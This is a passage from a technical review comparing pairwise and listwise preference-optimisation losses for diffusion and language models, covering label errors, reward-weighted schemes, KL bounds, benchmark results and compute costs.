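The number of evaluations and the memory for intermediate values grow in proportion to the length of the list. This also holds for the all-pairs loss and RankDPO if the program computes each implicit reward once and reuses it in every pair. Treating the 435 pairs in a list of 30 as separate training examples would take 1,740 evaluations rather than 60. *DimPO* (2026) gives the growth in the number of pairs as its reason for using a listwise loss to rank the many words in a language model's context.

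Memory still limits the length of a list for large image generators. Wang and colleagues processed one list at a time on each GPU and combined the gradients from 16 lists before each update. Even so, they needed shorter lists for SDXL than for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Karthik and colleagues took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs to train SDXL with RankDPO, using Syn-Pic's lists of four.

One way to save memory is to draw a few images at random from a long list at each training step. This fits the Plackett–Luce model, because the ranking of any subset follows the same model with the same rewards. Another way is to compute all the errors without gradients, use them to calculate a weight for each image's gradient, and then process the images one at a time with those weights fixed. This gives the same gradient as processing the whole list at once, provided the noise and timestep stay the same, and needs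 about as much memory as training on one image. It requires one extra evaluation of the trained model per image.

### When the ranking is wrong

One misplaced item in a ranked list can reverse several comparisons, whereas a wrong pairwise label reverses only one. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, D and a labeller swaps B and C, which are close in quality, one of the six pairs is wrong. At the start of training, this swaps the Plackett–Luce pushes on B and C, changing each by 0.5, and leaves those on A and D the same. If the labeller instead puts D first, ahead of A, B and C, three pairs are wrong and all four pushes change. D gets +0.75 instead of −1.08, and C falls from −0.08 to −1.08.

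The difference in loss between rankings grows once the model has learned the correct order. If A, B, C and D have scaled rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the Plackett–Luce loss is 0.41 for the correct ranking, 2.31 with B and C swapped, and 6.41 with D moved to first place.

RankDPO sharpens this contrast. If the recorded ranking is D, A, B, C and the four positions keep the same values of φ, the wrong pairs carry 87% of the weight, compared with half under the all-pairs loss. If only B and C are swapped, the wrong pair carries less than 3%, compared with one sixth. Karthik and colleagues argue that the discount makes training more robust to small errors, especially near the bottom of the list. The calculation supports that, but it also shows RankDPO depends heavily on the top image being right.

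Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of error on language models. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt, and damaged only the training labels. One kind of damage swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. They then measured Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

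| Training labels | Pairwise DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer first in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong answer first in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Putting a wrong answer first in 40% of the lists harmed the Plackett–Luce model as much as swapping the closest neighbours in every list. When every list had a wrong answer first, the pairwise model learned almost nothing. The Plackett–Luce model learned slightly more because the rest of each ranking was still in the right order.

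Plackett–Luce's advantage over pairwise DPO was less consistent on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. With undamaged labels, pairwise DPO scored 0.298 and Plackett–Luce scored 0.288. Plackett–Luce was clearly ahead only when every list had the wrong answer first.

The robust version in the last column assumes that a fraction ρ of each label's probability could belong to the worst possible ranking:

L_robust = (1 − ρ) L(recorded ranking) + ρ L(worst ranking)

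The worst ranking is the one with the highest loss under the current model. Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the images from lowest to highest implicit reward always gives this ranking. There is therefore no need to try every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four images and more than 3.6 million for ten.

With two images, if the model's ranking matches the label, the worst ranking is the reverse, and the loss reaches its minimum at a scaled margin of log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]. For ρ = 0.05 this is 2.94, so the loss increases once the model is more than 95% confident. If the model's ranking contradicts the label, the recorded ranking is already the worst one, and the method leaves the loss unchanged. The method therefore limits confidence in labels that the model has learned, but doesn't reduce the influence of a wrong label that contradicts the model's ranking.

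This may be why the improvements are modest. The column above uses ρ = 0.05, which lowered the score on undamaged labels from 0.362 to 0.347. With ρ = 0.10, the score with a wrong answer first in every list was 0.076, lower than with no correction. Wu and colleagues note that ρ needs tuning.

They also trained on fresh answers ranked by a reward model, and compared lists of two with lists of four. On Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer in 25.0% of cases with two answers per list and 23.8% with four. Longer lists did not help on their own, possibly because the reward model had to make finer distinctions. With the correction at ρ = 0.05, the figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%.

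The robust loss is also convex in the implicit rewards, so the argument about timesteps would also apply to diffusion models. But a diffusion model's implicit rewards come from one timestep and one draw of noise per image. Early in training, when the true differences between rewards are tiny, their order would partly reflect random noise, and the worst ranking could change from one training step to the next. Averaging several noise draws before sorting would make the ranking more stable but require more network evaluations.

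## Training on lists with reward scores

A ranking shows which of two images is better, and scores also show by how much. In the example by Chen and colleagues, four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Ranking them puts the second image ahead of the third and fourth, but the scores show that all three are poor compared with the first. Losses for scored lists use this information by weighting each image according to its reward.

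### Weights that sum to zero

The simplest loss of this kind multiplies each image's implicit reward s_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results:

L = −Σ w_i s_i

Lowering L raises the implicit reward of images with positive weights and lowers that of images with negative weights. The weights can't be arbitrary. Under the optimal model, each reward equals β log(p*/p_ref) + β log Z(c), so the weighted sum of the rewards is

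Σ w_i r_i = β Σ w_i log[p*(x_i | c) / p_ref(x_i | c)] + β log Z(c) Σ w_i

The last term vanishes if the weights for each prompt add up to zero. A preference pair is the smallest case, with weights of +1 and −1. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) states the same condition for a list split into good and bad images, where the two groups must have equal total weight.

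Subtracting the average reward for the prompt is an easy way to get such weights. The result is the image's advantage, which says how much better the image is than the others for the same prompt. Many methods also divide by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages the same spread for every prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

This standardised form comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models.

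### Group Preference Optimization

In Group Preference Optimization (GPO), Chen and colleagues use these advantages as the weights:

L = −Σ A_i s_i = Σ A_i (err_i − ref_i)

where err_i and ref_i are the denoising errors of the trained model and the reference model on the same noised image.

For each prompt, the model generates 32 training images from different starting noise. An automatic evaluator scores them, and the program converts the scores into advantages. The program then draws five random timesteps per image and updates the model. It does this three times, so each image is used at 15 timesteps. The updated model becomes the new reference and generates the next images.

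The evaluator depends on the task. For counting, an object detector compares the number of objects in the image with the number in the prompt. For written text, a text-recognition program measures how many of the requested words appear. Training with these rewards raised the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images with correct counts from 41.8% to 61.1%, and the share with correct text from 12.8% to 28.1%. For Wan 2.1, a smaller model, correct counts rose from 29.3% to 52.2%, but correct text rose only from 1.1% to 2.3%. Wan 2.1 almost never produced correct text before training, so its own images contained hardly any good examples to learn from.

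The reference model is frozen, so ref_i drops out of the gradient. GPO is therefore ordinary diffusion training with positive weights for good images and negative weights for poor ones, and the reference model doesn't constrain it. Chen and colleagues rely on a very small learning rate instead. The model quickly collapsed at a standard rate of 10⁻⁵, so they used rates 250 to 500 times smaller. They attribute the risk of collapse to training on the model's own images, which reduces variety.

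Chen and colleagues also tested weights of +1 for every image above the average and −1 for every image below it. Training started equally well but became increasingly unstable. They conclude that standardisation is critical, and give the example of a group of 32 in which only one image earns a reward. But the +1 and −1 weights for that group add up to −30, so the model can also lower the loss by denoising every image worse. Standardised weights would add up to zero, with 5.57 for the successful image and −0.18 for each of the others. The instability may therefore come from the unbalanced weights. Training with rewards that are centred but not divided by their standard deviation would test this.

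The same loss also works on a fixed dataset. In *VLM-Guided Group Preference Alignment for Diffusion-based Human Mesh Recovery*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion model that estimates a person's 3D pose from a photograph. The original model made 20 predictions per photograph, and an evaluator built on a vision-language model scored them. The average joint error for the best of 100 predictions per test image was 63.0 mm for the original model, 53.1 mm after pairwise DPO and 49.9 mm after training with the group loss, with the same evaluator used for both trained models. With an older evaluator, the group loss gave an error of 54.9 mm, so improving the evaluator helped more than changing the loss.

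Shen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, thousands of times higher than GPO's. Their network and data are very different from GPO's, but the result suggests that this loss does not always require a tiny learning rate. They describe β as controlling regularisation, but in this loss β multiplies every term equally, so it changes only the size of the gradient and does not keep the model near the reference.

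### Why the weighted sum is not equivalent to the all-pairs loss

Chen and colleagues arrive at GPO from the all-pairs loss, which adds up −log σ(β(s_i − s_j)) over every pair with the better image first. They note that log σ is monotonic, remove it, and call the result equivalent:

−Σ_{i<j} (s_i − s_j) = −Σ (N + 1 − 2i) s_i

For four images, the weights on the right are 3, 1, −1 and −3. GPO then replaces these rank weights with advantages.

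The equation itself is correct, but removing log σ changes the loss. Monotonicity only guarantees that both versions improve when a single pair's margin grows. A list has several pairs that share the same network, and the two versions disagree about how much each pair should count. If u is a pair's scaled margin, β(s_i − s_j), then near u = 0

−log σ(u) ≈ 0.693 − u/2 + u²/8

The weighted sum keeps only the −u/2. This is a good approximation at the start of training, when every margin is zero, and it gets worse as the model moves away from the reference:

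| Scaled margin u | −log σ(u) | First-order version | Push with log σ | Push without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 2.19 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.81 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

At a margin of 3, the first-order version still pushes the pair apart about ten times as hard as the original loss. At −3, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, the first-order version pushes only about half as hard as the original. Tiny changes in the denoising errors can produce such margins, so the approximation can fail early.

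Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, analysed the same expansion for language models. Their method is different from GPO, despite the shared initials. They show that the first-order term makes the model favour the winner, while the second-order term pulls it back towards the reference, so a loss without the second-order term has no such pull. The six loss functions they compared performed about equally well once β was tuned for each. All six are curved or have a bend, so this result does not cover GPO's straight-line loss.

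The weighted sum also has no lower bound, like the pairwise loss without −log σ. Suppose the reference model's error on the best of the four images is 0.12. Denoising that image perfectly would lower GPO's loss by only 1.73 × 0.12 = 0.21, but raising the errors on the other three could lower it without limit. This is another possible explanation for the collapse at ordinary learning rates. The method in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* avoids the problem by keeping a log-sigmoid around the whole weighted sum.

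Replacing the rank weights with advantages is a separate step, and it has a simple justification. If each pair counts in proportion to the difference in its rewards, the first-order loss becomes

−Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j) = −N Σ (r_i − mean(r)) s_i

Pairs with nearly equal rewards then have almost no influence, as Chen and colleagues intended. In their experiments, GPO did better than Diffusion-DPO, whether Diffusion-DPO was trained on all pairs or only on the pair with the largest reward difference. But GPO both changes the weights and drops the log-sigmoid, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

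### Diffusion LAIR and its finite targets

Diffusion LAIR (Listwise Advantage-weighted Implicit Reward), the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, adds a penalty that gives the loss a minimum. Its weights come from a softmax:

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ) − 1/N

The first term is a share of 1, which grows with the image's reward. Subtracting 1/N makes the weights add up to zero. If people's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model and τ = 1, the first term is the probability that a person would pick image i as the best of the list. A lower temperature τ exaggerates the differences between rewards, and a higher one evens them out. The loss is

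L = −Σ w_i s_i + (λ/N) Σ s_i²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the minimum, treat the implicit rewards as free variables. Each s_i appears only in its own terms, so its derivative is −w_i + 2λs_i/N. This is zero at

s_i* = N w_i / (2λ)

The second derivative, 2λ/N, is positive, so this is the only minimum. Completing the square shows what the loss does:

L = (λ/N) Σ (s_i − s_i*)² + a constant

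Diffusion LAIR therefore regresses each image's implicit reward toward a target and pulls it back if it overshoots. Because the penalty contains s_i², the reference model's error now affects the gradient. The penalty also has roughly the same effect as the second-order term that GPO drops. In the expansion of the all-pairs loss, that term is proportional to Σ_{i<j} (s_i − s_j)², which equals N Σ s_i² when the implicit rewards sum to zero, as the targets do.

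Wang and colleagues use λ = 0.00025, which gives targets of 1,459, −446, −492 and −522 for the four example images at τ = 1. If s were a difference between average denoising errors, as in the pseudocode for Diffusion-DPO, the first target would be impossible to reach, because an error of 0.12 cannot fall by more than 0.12. The penalty would then have almost no effect. But changing λ affected their results, so their s is probably on a much larger scale, for instance because it sums the error over the image and multiplies it by a timestep coefficient. Anyone reusing their λ would have to compute s in the same way.

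The targets also depend on list length. When one image has nearly all of the softmax weight, its target approaches (N − 1)/(2λ), which is 29 times as large in a list of 30 as in a pair. Wang and colleagues used one λ for all their lists, but suggest that it could be adjusted to the length.

### The bound on the KL divergence

Wang and colleagues use the finite targets to argue that λ limits how far the model moves from the reference. The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the targets, which exist only for the images in the list, extend to every image the reference model could generate while staying within a range of width Δ. The second is that an image's implicit reward, averaged over timesteps and noise, is proportional to its log-ratio, with a constant η:

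S*(x) = η log[p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)]

Since the second assumption is only approximate, they define a distribution p̃ by reweighting the reference model with exp(S*/η), as in the formula for p*. If Z is the normalising constant, the divergence of p̃ from the reference is

KL(p̃ ‖ p_ref) = E[S*/η] − log Z

The average of S*/η cannot exceed its largest value, and log Z cannot be below its smallest value, so the divergence is at most Δ/η. Within a list, the targets span at most N/(2λ). If the same range holds for all other images, then

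KL(p̃ ‖ p_ref) ≤ N / (2λη)

Doubling λ halves this bound. But the bound depends mostly on the first assumption, because the loss never measures s on images outside the list. Moreover, the bound applies to p̃, a distribution that a trained network may not reach. Wang and colleagues present the bound as an intuition about λ, not a guarantee.

The targets are also in tension with the second assumption. For images drawn from the reference model, the average of log(p/p_ref) is −KL(p_ref ‖ p), which is negative whenever the two models differ, but the targets average zero. A model therefore cannot meet them exactly on a large, representative sample of these images unless all the targets are zero.

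### Keeping the softmax in the loss

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, get finite targets without a quadratic penalty. They turn the rewards into shares q_i with the same softmax, turn the scaled implicit rewards βs_i into shares P_i, and train the second set to match the first:

L = log Σ_j exp(βs_j) − Σ q_i βs_i

The push on each image is q_i − P_i. At the start of training every P_i is 1/N, so the pushes equal Diffusion LAIR's weights. They shrink as P_i approaches q_i, and reach zero when the differences between the scaled implicit rewards equal the differences between the rewards, divided by τ. The full GDRO loss repeats this comparison for the second-best image, the third-best and so on, as the Plackett–Luce loss does. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the Plackett–Luce loss, which for two images is the Diffusion-DPO loss.

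This makes it possible to test what the scores add while keeping the rest of the loss the same. *GDRO* reports such a test on FLUX.1-dev, using groups of eight images and a reward between 0 and 1 for how accurately each image showed the requested text. A temperature of 0.05 worked best. At 0.5 the model learned too little, and at 0.025 training became unstable. Using only the ranking (τ = 0) gave a result between those for 0.05 and 0.025. The ranking therefore carried much of the useful information, and adding the scores helped only at a suitable temperature. Chance differences between runs may have contributed to the instability at 0.025, since temperature alone can't easily explain why τ = 0 did better.

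### The four images compared

The different methods give the four example images these weights:

| Image | Reward | Rank weight | Standardised reward | LAIR, τ = 1 | LAIR, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.07 | −1 | −0.59 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | −3 | −0.64 | −0.07 | −0.25 |

The signs and proportions of the weights matter more than their overall size, because the learning rate can compensate for the size. Rank weighting gives image B a positive weight because it beats two of the other three images, but every method that uses the scores gives it a negative weight because its reward is below the average of 0.28. Rank weighting also gives D a negative weight three times as large as C's, although their rewards differ by only 0.02.

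If the reward is the share of requested words that an image spells correctly, B's score is appropriate, because B gets only one word in ten right and there is no reason to imitate it. A low temperature also makes sense, because A is clearly better than the rest. If the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the result at τ = 1 is more appropriate. People would then prefer A to B only 69% of the time and pick A as the best of the four 43% of the time, so A should get a smaller advantage.

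Rank weights are the better choice when the order of the images is reliable but the gaps between their scores are not. A person's ranking contains no gaps, and a reward model may order images well while compressing the differences among the best ones. If B is really almost as good as A, its rank weight is right, whereas using its score would train the model against a good image. Rank weights also limit the damage from one mistaken high score, because they give A 75% of the upward push, while the score-based methods give it all of the push.

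### Nearly equal and miscalibrated scores

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the scores are close together. Without image A, standardising the other three rewards in the example gives B, C and D weights of 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. The gap between the best and worst images is then only 0.05, but the weights are almost as large as those produced by the gap of 0.85 when A was included. With Diffusion LAIR at τ = 1, the same three images get weights of 0.009, −0.001 and −0.008, so the list has little influence.

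Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect an illusory advantage. In their analysis of reinforcement learning with standardised rewards, the gradient is proportional to 1/std(r), so the smallest and least reliable differences are amplified most. They link this to oversaturated colours after training on the HPSv2 reward model, and to images that became unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising after training on another reward model, UnifiedReward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that standardisation gives a biased estimate of the true advantage. It recommends discarding prompts whose images have nearly equal rewards, using reward models that distinguish images better, or adjusting the division by the standard deviation.

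The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *GARDO* (2025) reports that this alone helps against reward hacking, because similar rewards then lead to small updates. However, prompts whose rewards vary widely then dominate training, and changing the reward's units changes the size of every update. Centring alone is suitable when a given reward gap means the same thing for every prompt, whereas standardisation suits rewards whose scale varies arbitrarily between prompts. Diffusion LAIR is closer to centring, since at high temperatures its weights are approximately (r_i − mean(r))/(Nτ).

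*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates like those in Syn-Pic, but gets them from a model that compares the images directly in pairs. This helps if the model compares similar images more reliably than it scores them. But if its choices are consistent, the win rates of the four example images are evenly spaced and standardise to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are the rank weights on a different scale, so image B is again pulled up. Win rates therefore protect against badly scaled scores but don't make the update smaller when there is little to learn.

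Rank weights depend only on the order of the reward scores. Standardised rewards stay the same if the scale changes or a constant is added to every score. Diffusion LAIR is also unaffected by an added constant, but it needs a new τ if the scale changes. No choice of weights corrects a reward model that consistently scores the wrong images higher. If it ranks a pretty but inaccurate image first, all three methods train the diffusion model to imitate that image.

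When all the scores in a group are equal, standardisation divides zero by zero, so Chen and colleagues skip the group. This happens easily with all-or-nothing rewards, so they give partial credit for nearly correct counts. Diffusion LAIR needs no special rule because its weights become zero, leaving only the penalty, which pulls the model's denoising errors on those images back towards the reference model's. Rank weights are the riskiest here, because a program that sorts tied images in an arbitrary order will train the model to prefer some of them over others despite their equal scores.

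## Choosing between pairs and lists

Methods that train on lists usually differ from their pairwise baselines in more than the loss. Their developers often also use newer images, relabel them with a reward model and process more images in each update. Any of these changes could improve the results on its own, so the most useful experiments change one thing at a time.

### RankDPO and pairwise DPO on the same images

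Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL on Syn-Pic with several losses and tested the resulting models on DPG-Bench. Supervised fine-tuning used the winner of each pair. Weighted fine-tuning used every image, weighted by its HPSv2.1 score. Pairwise DPO used the standard Diffusion-DPO loss, and another version weighted each pair by the difference in gain between its images. RankDPO multiplies that weight by the difference in rank discount.

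| Training on Syn-Pic | Prompt score | Visual quality | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 74.65 | 0.72 | 84.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.56 | 0.78 | 85.45 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 77.02 | 0.79 | 85.55 |
| Pairwise DPO | 78.84 | 0.81 | 86.27 |
| DPO with gain weights | 79.15 | 0.82 | 87.43 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 | 87.52 |

RankDPO raised the prompt score by 4.61 points over the original model. Pairwise DPO accounted for 4.19 of those points, the gain weights for 0.31, and the rank discount for 0.11. The gain from the rank discount is about a ninth of what SDXL gained from training on random labels, so it could easily be chance. Learning from the losing images mattered much more, since pairwise DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 2.28 points.

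The gain weights seem to help more on VQAScore, where they account for 1.16 of the 3.19 points gained. But VQAScore was one of the five reward models that ranked the training images, so part of that rise may come from training on rankings it helped produce. The gain weights also don't require a listwise loss. With only two images, the rank discount is constant, and RankDPO becomes pairwise DPO with gain weights.

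RankDPO has a larger lead, 2.52 points, over the public Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and scored 76.74. Replacing Pick-a-Pic's images and labels with Syn-Pic's while keeping the pairwise loss accounts for 2.10 of those points, and changing the loss accounts for the other 0.42. In a user study on 450 DPG-Bench prompts, people preferred RankDPO's images to the public model's, but that comparison also combines both changes.

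RankDPO also raised SDXL's GenEval score by 0.06, to 0.61, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's by 0.04, to 0.74. These results show that the whole procedure works on two generators, but isolating the effect of the ranking loss would require a pairwise run on the same data.

### The winner, the order and the scores

Wang and colleagues tested which part of a scored list matters most. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion LAIR on Pick-a-Pic lists scored by PickScore, using the full scores and two versions with less information. The winner-only version gave the best image a reward of 1 and all others 0. The order-only version replaced the rewards with equally spaced values from 1 for the best image to 0 for the worst. They also wrote their own implementation of RankDPO because the official code was unavailable. The test used 1,632 prompts from PartiPrompts, with five images per prompt.

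| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 21.243 | 0.165 |
| Diffusion-DPO, public model | 21.497 | 0.354 |
| RankDPO, reimplemented | 21.642 | 0.398 |
| LAIR, order only | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| LAIR, winner only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| LAIR, full scores (τ = 0.05) | 21.992 | 0.811 |

The winner-only version achieved 92% of the full method's gain in PickScore and 95% of its gain in ImageReward, while the order-only version achieved 64% of each gain. ImageReward is the more independent check because PickScore supplied the training scores.

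The order-only version did worse than the winner-only version even though the full order includes the winner, so its way of turning the order into weights must have held it back. If the temperature stayed at 0.05, the best image in a list of 17 gets 71% of the softmax weight and the second-best gets 20%, however far apart they are in quality. Training therefore always pulls the model towards the second-best image. Winner-only training never does this, and training with full scores does so only when the second-best image scores nearly as well as the best. A different spacing between ranks might have made the order more useful.

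RankDPO's low position calls for some caution, because researchers may tune a reimplemented baseline less well than the method they are proposing. Order-only LAIR also differs from RankDPO in its finite targets and its weighting, so the gap between them reflects more than the use of order.

On GenEval, LAIR raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.42 to 51.44 and that of SDXL from 55.05 to 59.16. Diffusion-DPO scored 43.28 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 57.23 with SDXL. Wang and colleagues took the baseline figures from the CRAFT paper and generated their own results with the same official scripts. SDXL's counting score fell from 42.81 to 39.69 with LAIR. However, Karthik and colleagues measured 39 for the original SDXL, so a difference of this size in one category may not be meaningful.

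LAIR's lead over Diffusion-DPO is 8.2 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 1.9 on SDXL. Its PickScore leads on PartiPrompts are 0.50 and 0.07, respectively. SDXL may have less to learn from Pick-a-Pic's older images, and it was also trained with shorter lists and a higher temperature. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of lists on either generator, because the public Diffusion-DPO models were trained on human choices, while LAIR was trained on PickScore's scores.

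### More images in each update

A more direct test of list length keeps the loss and the source of the labels fixed. Wang and colleagues varied the maximum number of images per list on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested each model on 100 prompts:

| Maximum list length | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.886 | 0.718 |
| 8 | 21.909 | 0.740 |
| 16 | 21.960 | 0.785 |
| 30 | 21.950 | 0.748 |

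When limited to two images, LAIR is a pairwise method that uses scores. This version came within 0.08 of the best PickScore in the table, while Diffusion-DPO trailed the full method by 0.50 on the complete set of prompts. Most of LAIR's lead over Diffusion-DPO therefore probably comes from the PickScore labels, the quadratic penalty or other training settings. Longer lists brought little or no improvement, even though they put many more images into each update.

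Using more images may even make training less effective if every pair counts equally. In the four-image test described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO learned more from the pair with the largest reward difference than from all six pairs, and that GPO did better than either version. They report only training curves, not final scores.

A separate experiment varied GPO's group size from 8 to 64 while training Wan 2.1 to draw the right number of objects. Across five random seeds, larger groups made training more stable and gave better final results. But the batch grew with the group, so each update also averaged over more images. When the model generates its own training data, larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare success. If the model succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of 8 and 81% in a group of 32.

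### Why averaging over pairs can help

The fullest comparison of pairs and groups comes from language models. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, collected answers from 16 models for each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For their smaller models they labelled the eight highest-scoring answers good and the eight lowest-scoring bad, then discarded the scores. The largest model used groups of eight. The table gives average results on benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following:

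| Training on each prompt | Gemma 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random good–bad pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Best answer against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| All good–bad pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

On both OLMo models, training on the best and worst answers closed more than half the gap between training on a random pair and training on all pairs. On Gemma, the random pair did best of the three. The other group losses tested gave results close to the all-pairs loss, which suggests the exact form of the loss matters less than the choice of examples. All these runs also included ordinary likelihood training on good answers.

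Leng and colleagues explain the benefit of all pairs through the variance of the gradient. Let g_pair be the gradient from one random good–bad pair, g_all the average gradient over all such pairs for the prompt, and μ the average over the whole dataset. Then

E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖²

The left side is the variance of the gradient when training on a random pair. The first term on the right, B, is the variation between prompts, which remains after averaging over each prompt's pairs. The last term, W, is the variation due to which pair is chosen for a given prompt, and averaging removes it. For example, suppose a prompt has four good–bad pairs whose gradients for some weight are 1, 2, 3 and 6. A random pair gives any one of these, whereas the average is always 3. Both methods have the same expected gradient, so they optimise the same objective, but the gradient of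 the all-pairs loss varies less.

Despite this argument, lists may not be the best use of a fixed budget. With 16 answers, one can train on all the pairs for one prompt, with gradient variance B, or on one random pair from each of eight prompts, with variance (B + W)/8. The list gives the steadier gradient only if W is more than seven times B. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, every method was trained on the same number of prompts, so training on groups of 16 used eight times as many answers as training on single pairs.

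For diffusion models, the choice of timestep also adds variation. Averaging over the pairs in a list does not remove this variation if all the images share a timestep, whereas separate prompts can each use a different timestep. Lists are therefore most attractive when the images already exist and new prompts are scarce.

Adding more answers per prompt also has diminishing returns. On OLMo 3 7B, results with most of the group losses improved steadily as the group grew from two answers to eight, but a group of 16 gave only marginal improvements or slight declines. Leng and colleagues suggest that the extra comparisons add less new information and more noise. LAIR's results with different list lengths show a similar pattern, although they come from only 100 prompts.

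### Compute and memory

Reported training times for SDXL favour the list methods:

| Method | Images in the training set | A100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 1.0 million | 30 |
| MaPO | 1.0 million | 25 |
| RankDPO | 0.24 million | 6 |
| LAIR | 1.0 million | 6 |

The figures for LAIR come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Karthik and colleagues. RankDPO's figure excludes the 10 GPU-days they used to generate and score Syn-Pic. A team that builds the dataset for a single training run would need 16 GPU-days in total, which reduces RankDPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO from a factor of five to a factor of two. LAIR also needs a reward model to score about a million images before training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAIR took about 24 GPU-hours to train.

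Much of the saving comes from shorter training. RankDPO used 400 updates and LAIR used 1,500 on SDXL. A listwise loss does not reduce the compute needed for each image, since every image still passes through both models.

Merging pairs into lists saves some computation on Pick-a-Pic because the same image often appears in several pairs. One pass over the 851,000 pairs without ties processes 1.7 million images, counting repeats. The whole dataset contains only about 1.03 million distinct images, so one pass over complete lists takes about 40% fewer network evaluations.

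Lists also need more memory than pairs. Leng and colleagues tested the two-pass method described earlier on a single H100 GPU and found that memory use stayed almost constant as the group grew, though the method modestly increased training time. Processing all the answers at once ran out of memory on larger groups.

In another test, splitting each group into separate pairs kept memory low but was much slower, because a group with eight good and eight bad answers contains 64 good–bad pairs, or 128 answers to process instead of 16. A team with little memory can still train on lists by using the two-pass method, if it is willing to write the extra code.

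### A rule for choosing

Pairwise DPO is the natural choice when each prompt has only one pair. If many pairs share a prompt, merging them saves computation, but the loss should include only comparisons that people made or that follow by transitivity. If people picked a favourite and left the rest unordered, the loss should compare the favourite with the others, but not the others with each other. LAIR's winner-only result suggests that leaving out those comparisons may do little harm.

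When several images are fully ranked, a good first experiment is to train on the best and worst as a pair. This takes little compute, needs no new loss, and gave more than half of the available improvement on two of Leng and colleagues' three models. A listwise loss is worth adding if it beats this baseline on the same images. RankDPO suits rankings with a reliable first place, while an all-pairs loss is safer when labellers may have put the wrong image first. Using the whole order may not help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the order-only version of LAIR scored below the winner-only version.

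If the images have scores, the main question is whether the gaps between them mean anything. One can check this with a few thousand human comparisons that the reward model did not train on. Group the pairs by their difference in score, then see how often people choose the higher-scoring image:

- If agreement rises steadily with the gap, the scores carry useful information and a loss such as LAIR can use them. The temperature can come from the same data: if people agree with the scores 73% of the time at a gap of 0.1, then τ = 0.1 matches the Plackett–Luce model. The exact value may not matter much, since LAIR's PickScore changed by less than 0.06 between τ = 0.01 and τ = 1.
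- If people usually agree with the order but larger gaps bring no more agreement, the scores are useful only for ranking.
- If agreement stays near 50%, no loss can repair the labels, and the money is better spent on human choices or a better reward model.

Memory should be the last consideration in this decision. If memory is tight and the two-pass method is too much work, lists of four to eight images are a reasonable compromise, because the tests of list length showed little benefit from longer lists on fixed datasets. But online training on rare successes may justify groups of 32.

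### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the losses using the same images, labels and compute, with people judging the results. Karthik and colleagues kept the training data fixed but compared the losses with automatic scores. Wang and colleagues compared their method with public models trained on different labels. Bai and colleagues report that Diffusion-LPO consistently beats pairwise baselines, but their merged lists include comparisons absent from the original pairs.

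A fair comparison of pairwise and listwise losses could use four images per prompt, ranked by people, and train the same generator with each loss. Every method would get the same number of network evaluations, so a method that uses two images per prompt could make twice as many updates as one that uses all four. Each method would also need the same amount of tuning, and several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

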